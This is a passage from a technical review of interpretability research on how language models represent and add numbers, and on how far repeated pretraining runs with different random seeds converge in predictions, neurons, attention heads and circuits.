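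Splitting numbers into three-digit chunks makes the network do modular addition, because each output chunk is the sum of two input chunks, plus any carry, modulo 1,000. In 123,700 + 456,600 = 580,300, the last chunks, 700 and 600, add up to 1,300, so the network has to output 300 and carry 1.

The numbers 1,300 and 300 leave the same remainder when divided by 2, 5 or 10, because their difference, 1,000, is divisible by all three. Dividing by 7 leaves 5 for 1,300 but 6 for 300. A network that tracks remainders for 2, 5 and 10 therefore doesn't need to change them when going from 1,300 to 300, which would explain why it learned those remainders.

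The addition problems use single-token numbers whose sums stay below 1,000, so the sums never wrap around. The same examples therefore fit ordinary addition, addition modulo 1,000 and addition modulo 1,111 equally well, and the task doesn't favour any one set of periods. The models also used the same vectors to represent input numbers and to score possible answers, so any structure that helped with the answers directly shaped the embeddings.

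However, in the AdamW runs on short numbers, one seed eventually generalized to new pairs, while the other never fitted all its training pairs. Some of the variation in their representations is therefore between a run that solved the task and one that didn't.

A comparison on six-digit addition is cleaner because only the tokenizer changed. A tokenizer that split numbers into three-digit chunks led to the usual peaks and readable remainders, but one that gave most six-digit numbers their own token led to neither. But with a vocabulary of up to a million numbers, each one appears much less often in training, which could also have prevented the network from learning the pattern.

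The number base also mattered. Training on addition in base 15 made the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 readable, instead of those for 2, 5 and 10. Training in base 16 produced peaks at seemingly arbitrary periods and no readable remainders. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 each split into two factors with no common divisor, as the Chinese Remainder Theorem requires, while 16 does not.

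This can't be the whole explanation, because networks also form circles for addition modulo 59, which is prime. The base-16 network may also have formed circles, but at periods that a test for small remainders would miss. If so, base 16 would resemble the prime moduli, where the task makes circles likely but doesn't determine their frequencies.

### Encodings shared between model families

Other studies compared how models encode a number's full value, not only its remainders. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, trained classifiers to recover a number's exact value from its embedding. The classifiers had to identify numbers left out of training, so they could succeed only by finding a pattern that extends to new numbers. A classifier built from sine and cosine waves was almost perfectly accurate for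 most models in the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. Classifiers that assumed numbers were encoded along a straight line or as binary digits did worse.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings showed little of the wave pattern, yet it got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Accurate arithmetic therefore doesn't require wave-like embeddings, although the model's later layers could still build the wave pattern.

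*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from the same three families. The models' similarity matrices matched better for numbers than for other tokens, though some Phi models were less well aligned. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in every model.

The word "universal" in the title is a little strong. The comparison of similarities ignores rotation, so it shows that the models share a geometry, but not that one model could use another's vectors. Štefánik and colleagues successfully transferred classifiers, but only between layers of the same model. All the models in both studies give every number from 0 to 999 its own token. Because tokenization affects addition, models that tokenize numbers digit by digit would be a harder test.

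### Does a shared encoding mean a shared algorithm?

Researchers disagree about how pretrained models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that the models use a version of the Clock algorithm. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that the models combine many narrow rules instead of using a single algorithm.

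| | Trigonometric account | Heuristics account |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B |
| Studied most closely | GPT-J | Llama3-8B |
| Problems | Addition of numbers from 0 to 99 | Four operations on single-token numbers |
| Fit to important neurons | Fitted waves keep about 75% of their performance | Rules match 91% of them |

The accounts have two models in common, so the choice of model can't fully explain their disagreement. Their percentages measure different things and don't show which account is better.

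**The trigonometric account.** Kantamneni and Tegmark model each number as a *helix*, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. In GPT-J, addition then takes four steps:

1. The model places $a$ and $b$ on helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. Feedforward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$.
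4. Feedforward layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

They tested the first step by patching a fitted helix of nine numbers in place of the model's activity for $a$. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activity. The fit for $a+b$ also worked well in GPT-J but less well in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three. They suspect that Llama's feedforward layers, which multiply two signals together, allow other methods.

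The evidence is weakest for the third step. Clock requires products such as $\cos wa\cos wb$, and Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate that calculation. They show that the models represent $a$ and $b$ as helices and then produce a helix for $a+b$. In small networks, Pizza also turns circles for the inputs into a circle for their sum, so this evidence doesn't establish that the models use Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that Clock could be one of several methods working together.

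**The heuristics account**

Nikankin and colleagues first located the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, these parts preserved 96% of the correct answer's normalized score when the researchers replaced the activity of everything else with its average. Within these parts, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for each operation.

Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron is active when the answer lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a particular remainder after division by a given number. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. If one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180 and another raises those of answers ending in 8, then 158, 168 and 178 get a boost from both. With a third neuron for answers from 130 to 160, only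 158 would get a boost from all three.

When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The rules therefore predict which neurons matter for which problems. But the 96% figure measures the located parts, not how well the rules describe what those parts compute. The 91% figure includes some loose fits, because a neuron counted as following a rule if the overlap between the problems that activated it most and the rule's problems exceeded 0.6.

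### Both accounts in one model

A neuron can fit both descriptions. One that follows a wave of period 10 in $a+b$ is most active when the answer has a certain last digit, which matches one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules. Slower waves and the straight part of the helix could produce neurons that respond to a range of answers. The combination of these two kinds of neurons resembles McCracken and colleagues' approximate cosets, in which each group of neurons narrows down the answer.

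Nikankin and colleagues call the wave-based account partial because many neurons follow other kinds of rules. Their own account is also partial, because it lists the rules without explaining how the model performs the calculations that some of them require. A neuron can detect that a sum is large by adding up its inputs and applying a threshold, but detecting that a sum ends in 8 requires a calculation that wraps around.

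Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, suggest that many of the rules are fragments of a digit-by-digit method. In Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, they found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. They ran a model on 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activity of its units neurons with their activity from 261 + 512 = 773. The answer should then be 573, with only the last digit changed. In Llama 3 8B, the answer changed as expected in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70B model, the rates were 15% to 33.5%.

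The groups fit some of the rules. A neuron that detects even answers was in the units group, and one that detects answers from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. But Baeumel and colleagues checked only a small selection of neurons this way. The groups were also large, together covering about 60% of the feedforward neurons per layer in Llama 3 8B, so the evidence for separate digit processing is stronger than the evidence for a compact algorithm.

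Tokenization affects how many digits such a method has to produce at once. A model that writes 578 as one token needs all three digits together, whereas a model that writes one digit at a time can work out the 7 and the 8 later. Baeumel and colleagues studied Gemma 2 9B, which writes single digits. At the point where the model writes the first digit, they found a large group for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens and none for the units.

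### The same waves in different roles

Language models represent months on a circle, but this does not guarantee that they add months modulo 12. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B adds in base 10, using the same neurons as for ordinary sums, and converts the result back to a month in its late layers. To find the month six months after August, it would compute 8 + 6 = 14 and convert 14 to February.

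In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of what the waves do in two models. They found a small set of directions in each model's activity that control its answer. Swapping the activity along these directions between two problems tends to swap the answers. Swapping it along only the 11 directions closest to the periodic pattern recovered about 84% of the full effect in Llama3.1-8B but only about 23% in Gemma4-12B-it. Gemma's 11 remaining directions recovered about 7% on their own, and the full effect appeared only when both sets were swapped together.

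The comparison somewhat favours Llama, because 11 directions were a larger share of its full set of 16 than of Gemma's 22. But when Juan and colleagues steered the models along the periodic directions alone, the intended number became Llama's top prediction 52% of the time and Gemma's about 5% of the time, which is close to chance. The periodic pattern was visible in both models, but it affected Llama's answers much more.

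Tokenization may account for part of this difference too. Gemma writes its answer one digit at a time. Juan and colleagues found that it keeps the rest of the number in directions that barely affect the current digit. When they swapped the activity in those directions between two numbers with the same first digit, the first digit stayed the same and the next one changed to match the other number's in 77.6% of cases. The two models also differ in architecture, training data and later fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show which of these gave the waves their different roles, or whether another seed would have done the same.

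## How often repeated pretraining runs of language models diverge

Most comparisons of large language models, like the one between Llama and Gemma, involve models that differ in design, training text and seed all at once. For example, *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) looks for the same circuits in two such families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Isolating the effect of the seed requires pretraining one design several times on the same data, which is so expensive that researchers have mostly done it with small models.

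*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public collection of repeated pretraining runs. It covers five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and adds nine runs to the existing one at each size, for a total of fifty. Each run processed about 300 billion tokens and saved 154 checkpoints. A new seed changed both the starting weights and how the text was shuffled into batches. EleutherAI, the research group that built Pythia, has also released some runs with 160 million weights in which only the starting weights differ.

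Other families include 25 runs of BERT and ten of GPT-2, split between two sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues also mention ten runs of Llama-2-7B on 210 billion tokens that had not been released. The largest language models are rarely trained more than once, so nobody knows how often two runs of the same model would learn different algorithms. The evidence has to come from models hundreds or thousands of times smaller.

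### How far apart the predictions are

A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far apart two runs' probabilities are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)},$$

where $p(s)$ and $p'(s)$ are the probabilities that the two runs give to token $s$. It is zero when the runs agree exactly. If only two tokens are possible, and one run gives them 80% and 20% while the other gives 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.09. If the second run reverses the first run's odds, it is about 0.83.

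Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this over pairs of runs and 4,662 tokens of text, using five seeds for each of the five Pythia sizes. The runs went through four phases:

| Training steps | Similarity between runs | What the models do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Give every token nearly the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Learn how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Start to use the context |
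| From 2,000 | Rises slowly in the larger models | Get better at learning from context |

Throughout the third phase, the runs got steadily better at predicting text while their predictions moved apart. This can happen because all the runs start by giving uniform probabilities, so they agree almost perfectly but predict badly. Each run then learns different facts about context first.

In the last phase, runs of larger models reconverged faster. Runs of the smallest models hardly reconverged, and finished about as far apart as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions. The trend could be slightly stronger than it looks, because their five seeds include one on which the 410-million-weight model trained badly.

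Runs converged more on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of" than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they were less alike at the end of training than before it began. The last two phases also appeared in repeated runs of BERT, and all four were roughly visible when the Pythia models had to choose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence.

The slow return can't show that large models settle on one algorithm, because divergence measures only how much their predictions differ. Two models that predicted text perfectly would have a divergence of zero even if they used different algorithms. Larger models predict text better, so their predictions have to draw closer to each other at some point.

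### Agreement on answers

Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers to multiple-choice questions with those of the original run of the same size. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, this time on a scale from 0 to 1. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. They suspect that the early peak is an artefact, because at that point all the models tend to pick the same wrong answer.

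With four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs agree on about 62% of questions. Two runs that were each right half the time and otherwise independent would agree on only a third. Changing the seed still changes the answer to more than a third of the questions, even though average accuracy was nearly the same for almost every run. McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned copies of BERT, which shared a pretrained model, had a kappa of about 0.9, though on a different task with higher accuracy.

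Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found much more uniform behavior across runs. They trained the Pythia transformer, Mamba and RWKV (a modern recurrent network) with six seeds each. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities that any two of these models gave to words in context had a correlation of at least 0.93, even across architectures. All the models' predictions first resembled plain word frequencies, then the statistics of two-word sequences, then those of longer ones. Existing models with up to 12 billion weights followed the same pattern. Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' predictions: a word's frequency, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how similar its meaning is to the context.

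Runs can correlate at 0.93 while their predictions diverge, partly because correlation ignores some differences. Fehlauer and colleagues give the example of two models that predict from word frequencies alone, one much more confident than the other. Their correlation would be close to 1 although their probabilities differ. Any competent model also gives "the" a higher probability than "walrus" in most places, which raises the correlation even if the models use context differently. Michaelov and colleagues' runs were also short, stopping at about 2 billion tokens, whereas the sharp divergence in Pythia lasted until about 4 billion.

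Repeated runs seem to learn in a similar order, even at the level of individual tokens. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* tracked the loss on a million tokens across five runs and found that the loss on an individual token often jumped or dropped suddenly, and that these changes were surprisingly consistent across runs.

### Larger models and their benchmark scores

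For models above 410 million weights, there is little evidence except benchmark scores. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Perplexity and scores on one test of common-sense sentence endings were fairly stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) retrained a model with 3 billion weights from three seeds, and scores on a grammar benchmark differed by up to 1.6 points. As a result, the apparent effect of an extra training stage ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. For every category of downstream task, however, the effect had the same sign in all three seeds.

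The starting weights and the order of the data seem to contribute about equally to variation in final loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of models with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources acted independently, the combined standard deviation would be about 0.0105. The lower observed value fits the idea that a small disturbance is enough to change where a run ends up, and that further disturbances add little. However, each condition had only five runs, so the estimates are rough.

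In the same experiments, averaging the predictions of several runs lowered the loss. Averaging can only help if the runs make different predictions, so this is further evidence that models with nearly equal losses aren't interchangeable. Varying either source of randomness alone gave most of the benefit.

### Runs that go wrong

Van der Wal and colleagues checked fifty Pythia runs for any whose final accuracy on at least one of four tasks was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They found two, both among the ten runs with 410 million weights, the largest size tested. These were also the only runs in which the training loss rose suddenly.

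To find when the two outlier runs began to differ from the others, the researchers summarised each checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their overall size and spread, and fitted a model that sorts checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered the third state early, never made the usual move to the fourth, and later returned to states they had already left. These differences began long before the outliers' accuracy dropped.

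The record of states predicted a run's final accuracy only when it covered at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, too late for a usable early warning. Even the good fit to complete runs rests on ten data points, including the two outliers.

These two runs are probably better evidence of unstable training than of different algorithms, since they did worse than the others. They were also identified by their low accuracy, so this test would have missed a run that reached the usual accuracy with an unusual algorithm.

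### Neurons and attention heads

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, asked how many individual neurons recur from seed to seed. They ran five GPT-2 models on 100 million tokens and looked for each neuron's best match in every other model. Some neurons will match by luck, so they subtracted a baseline:

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j \rho^{m}_{ij}-\max_j \bar\rho^{m}_{ij}\Big).$$

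Here $\rho^{m}_{ij}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho^{m}_{ij}$ is the same correlation after randomly mixing model $m$'s neurons. A neuron counted as *universal* if $\varrho_i$ exceeded 0.5.

In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, were universal, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so about 1,500 were universal, slightly more than in GPT-2 medium, which has almost three times as many neurons. Size can't fully explain the difference, because 1.26% of neurons were universal in a Pythia model close in size to GPT-2 small.

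The universal neurons tended to have simple functions. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another responded to medical text. They were usually inactive and occasionally very active, and a neuron with a good match in one other model tended to have a good match in all the others.

One-to-one matching misses features that runs spread over different numbers of neurons, so these results don't show that 96% to 99% of what the models learn depends on the seed. The share of neurons that match also depends on an arbitrary cutoff. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) counted matches between pairs of the same five small models. Late in training, 11.3% of neurons matched at a cutoff of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6.

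Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions far more than switching off all the rest. Some difference is expected, because Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons have larger weights than others. But the rest make up about 94% of the neurons in the feedforward layers, and it would be very surprising if a model could work without them. The result needs repeating, ideally with control groups of equal size.

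Attention heads also develop consistently across runs in some ways and differently in others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, measuring the average share of attention each head gave that token. In every run, heads that specialize in this appeared at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, but their location varied. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others.

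The curves for two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it suggests, because two curves that each rise once at about the same time will always correlate strongly, and most of Trott's 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what the models use them for. When Bali and colleagues matched attention patterns for all heads, the middle layers were the least stable.

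### Whole circuits

A stricter comparison would trace the complete circuit for one task in several pretrained models that differ only in seed, and count how many use the same algorithm. Nobody seems to have published such a study. Bali and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that, as far as they knew, nobody had previously compared even single attention heads across seeds in GPT-type models.

The nearest substitute is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, with one run per size. The main task was to complete the sentence about John giving Mary a drink, which Sun and Toneva also used. In the circuit for this task, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this signal to reduce later heads' attention to "John". Name-mover heads then copy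 "Mary" to the output, while other heads lower the score of the repeated name.

To check whether each step mattered, the researchers disabled the heads responsible for it and compared the damage with that from disabling everything that could have affected the step. The resulting scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. Every model from 160 million weights up had the same steps, except that the 160-million-weight model had no heads dedicated to spotting duplicate tokens.

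Each model size started from its own random weights, so a shared starting point can't explain their similarity. The study is therefore indirect evidence that runs with different seeds also learn similar solutions, at least in the general scheme they use for a simple task. However, all the sizes trained on the same text in the same order. Language models can also learn other schemes, given the difference Sun and Toneva found between Pythia and GPT-2.

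Individual attention heads gained and lost roles even within one run. In the 160-million-parameter model, one name-mover head lost its role after about 30 billion tokens. Late in training, a head that had specialized in the next item of a sequence, such as Friday after Thursday, stopped doing so just as another took over. The models' performance barely changed. If components can change within a single run while the algorithm stays the same, then finding different components in two runs is weak evidence that their algorithms differ.

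Unreliable tools will also complicate the full comparison. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) applied two standard circuit-finding methods to the same models and tasks. The two methods' circuits for a given task overlapped by only 0.23, meaning that 23% of the parts in either circuit were in both. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A low overlap between circuits from two seeds would therefore mean little without a baseline from a single model, as with sparse autoencoders.

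A model may not have a single circuit for each task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) split tasks into variants, for example by putting a sentence in the active or the passive voice. A circuit found on one variant often failed to explain the same model's behaviour on another. Two runs might therefore contain the same mechanisms but use them on different sentences.

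Repeated runs are easier to compare on small synthetic tasks. *What needs to go right for an induction head* (2024) studied the formation of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token after it will come next again. The main findings about the necessary sub-circuits held across five seeds.

### Activity that matches after a rotation

Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven properties of words and texts, such as part of speech and topic, and the probes did about equally well on every seed. They report that representations are stable across seeds. Similar probe performance shows that the runs encode the same information, but it is only weak evidence that they encode it in the same way.

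McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, addressed the second question. McCann, an independent researcher working alone, used nine runs of Pythia with 70 million weights and trained a sparse autoencoder on one run's residual stream. When applied to the other runs, the autoencoder did worse than simply guessing their average activity in every layer from the second block on. McCann then looked for the rotation that best aligns two runs,

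$$R=\arg\min_{R^\top R=I}\lVert X_2R-X_1\rVert_F,$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ hold the two runs' activity on the same text. After this rotation the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

This supports the view that the runs share much of their geometry but differ in its orientation. Bali and colleagues' finding that the residual stream is relatively steady also supports this view, since their measure, CKA, ignores rotation. But several details make McCann's result weaker evidence than it appears from the headline numbers.

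The baseline was random noise with the same average and pattern of variation as real activity, and it scored between 0.94 and 0.98, according to *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's own summary of the work. An autoencoder can therefore score well on activity that contains no meaningful features. A high score shows that the rotation lined up the main directions of variation, but not that the same features were active on the same words.

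McCann also found that the rotations look completely random. For a rotation in $d$ dimensions,

$$\lVert R-I\rVert_F^2=2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

and the trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so with 512 dimensions the distance should be about √1024 = 32. The average was 31.99. This makes sense if the random starting weights favour no direction. However, the best rotation between two unrelated sets of activity would look random too, so this part of the result can't show that the runs have anything in common.

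The directions in which the autoencoders write their features already matched between runs before any alignment, with an average best similarity of over 0.9. If one run's activity were a randomly rotated copy of the other's, its features would be rotated too, and the best matches should be far weaker, around 0.2. The features may match because the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many features barely moved. Training each autoencoder from its own seed would test this.

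McCann also trained a transformer with 104,000 weights to track nested brackets, from five seeds that shared fixed input and output weights. After aligning the runs, McCann used the importance of each component in one run to predict its importance in the others. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, far below the target of 0.99. This failure may be the most informative result, because it shows that similar activity did not mean that corresponding components had the same function. McCann says that nobody has tested the rotation account on models with ten billion weights or more.

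### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that as models grow they converge toward one representation of the world behind their data, even when they learn from different kinds of data such as images and text. Trott notes that if the hypothesis is right, larger and better language models might also converge on more similar mechanisms.

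Some of the evidence on seeds is consistent with larger models converging more. Larger Pythia models returned to closer agreement across seeds, and Trott found that previous-token heads grew more similarly in two large models than in two small ones. Some large models also share encodings of numbers.

The hypothesis is hard to test, though, because large language models are trained on much of the same text. A resemblance between them could come from that text rather than the world it describes, as the periodic peaks in number embeddings can. The result also depends on the similarity measure, as *From Plato to Aristotle* showed for CKA.

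The larger problem with applying the hypothesis to algorithms is that it is about representations, and models can use the same representation differently, as Llama and Gemma do with their number patterns.

### Compared with small networks

The table sets some of these results beside those from synthetic tasks.

| Task and source | Size | Seeds | Level compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffles of five cards (Chughtai and colleagues) | 1 hidden layer | 50 | Components of the algorithm | Same general scheme, different components |
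| Sorting (Gatmiry and colleagues) | 2 attention layers | 100 | Algorithm | 26 runs learned one algorithm at equal starting scales |
| Forming questions, mixed data (Qin and colleagues) | 6 layers | 50 | Behaviour on unfamiliar sentences | Different rules, and many unstable runs |
| Flip-flop and three other tasks (Huang and colleagues) | mostly 128 recurrent units | 50 per condition | Dynamics | More alike on harder tasks |
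| Nested brackets (McCann) | 104,000 weights | 5 | Importance of components | Correlation of 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Text (Fehlauer and colleagues) | 14 to 410 million weights | 5 per size | Output probabilities | Larger models return to closer agreement |
| Text (van der Wal and colleagues) | 14 to 410 million weights | 10 per size | Answers | Kappa of about 0.5, two outliers |
| Text (Gurnee and colleagues) | GPT-2 small and medium | 5 per size | Single neurons | 4.2% and 1.3% recur |
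| Text (Trott) | 14 to 410 million weights | 9 per size | Previous-token heads | Same timing, different places |
| Text (McCann) | 70 million weights | 9 | Residual stream | Similar after a rotation |
| Text (Tigges and colleagues) | 160 million to 2.8 billion weights | 1 per size | Circuit for one task | Same general scheme |

Researchers have sorted whole runs by algorithm only on synthetic tasks, which are also the tasks on which they found clear splits. This pattern may reflect which runs they could sort as much as how the networks differ, so the lower half of the table is not evidence that pretraining removes such splits.

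On ordinary test questions, the pretrained models disagree more than the small ones. Every run that solves a sorting task gives the same answers on lists of the usual length, because each list has one correct order. Language models get many questions wrong, and they can make different errors even when they work in much the same way. A kappa of 0.5 therefore can't show how much of the disagreement comes from different algorithms and how much from different errors.

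The number of seeds limits what agreement between runs can show. If half of all runs learn each of two algorithms, three runs will all match a quarter of the time, and five runs about 6% of the time. If ten runs all agree, as many as a quarter of all runs could still learn a different algorithm, at 95% confidence. If fifty runs all agree, that upper limit drops to about 6%. Most work on circuits uses one run per model size, which gives no useful limit.

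### What to expect at larger scale

There are good reasons to expect larger models to diverge less. They are wider, and wider networks generally agreed more in small experiments. A language model also uses one set of weights for thousands of tasks. A feature that serves many of them is more constrained than one that serves a single task, and extra requirements made the dynamics of recurrent networks more alike. The trend in Fehlauer and colleagues' predictions fits both.

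But larger models are also deeper, and in Bali and colleagues' models the gap between the most and least stable layers grew with depth. Larger models also have more redundancy, and when several heads can do the same job, the seed and the point at which training stops may both help determine which head does it. Larger models can also hold algorithms that a small model can't. Similarly, only the six-layer networks in the question task consistently followed one rule or the other. Tigges and colleagues warn that the agreement they found may not extend to harder tasks, which allow more solutions.

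These arguments mostly concern different levels, so they can all be right. Width and shared tasks should make predictions and broad features more alike, while depth and redundancy let runs differ in which components they use. It's less clear whether runs will learn the same algorithm for a particular task. When a small early lead determines which method a run learns, extra width doesn't stop runs from diverging, as the three-layer version of the tied example showed. But a large model can also keep two methods and use each on different inputs. Two runs would then differ in how much they rely on each method, and whether they learned the same algorithm would no longer have a yes-or-no answer.
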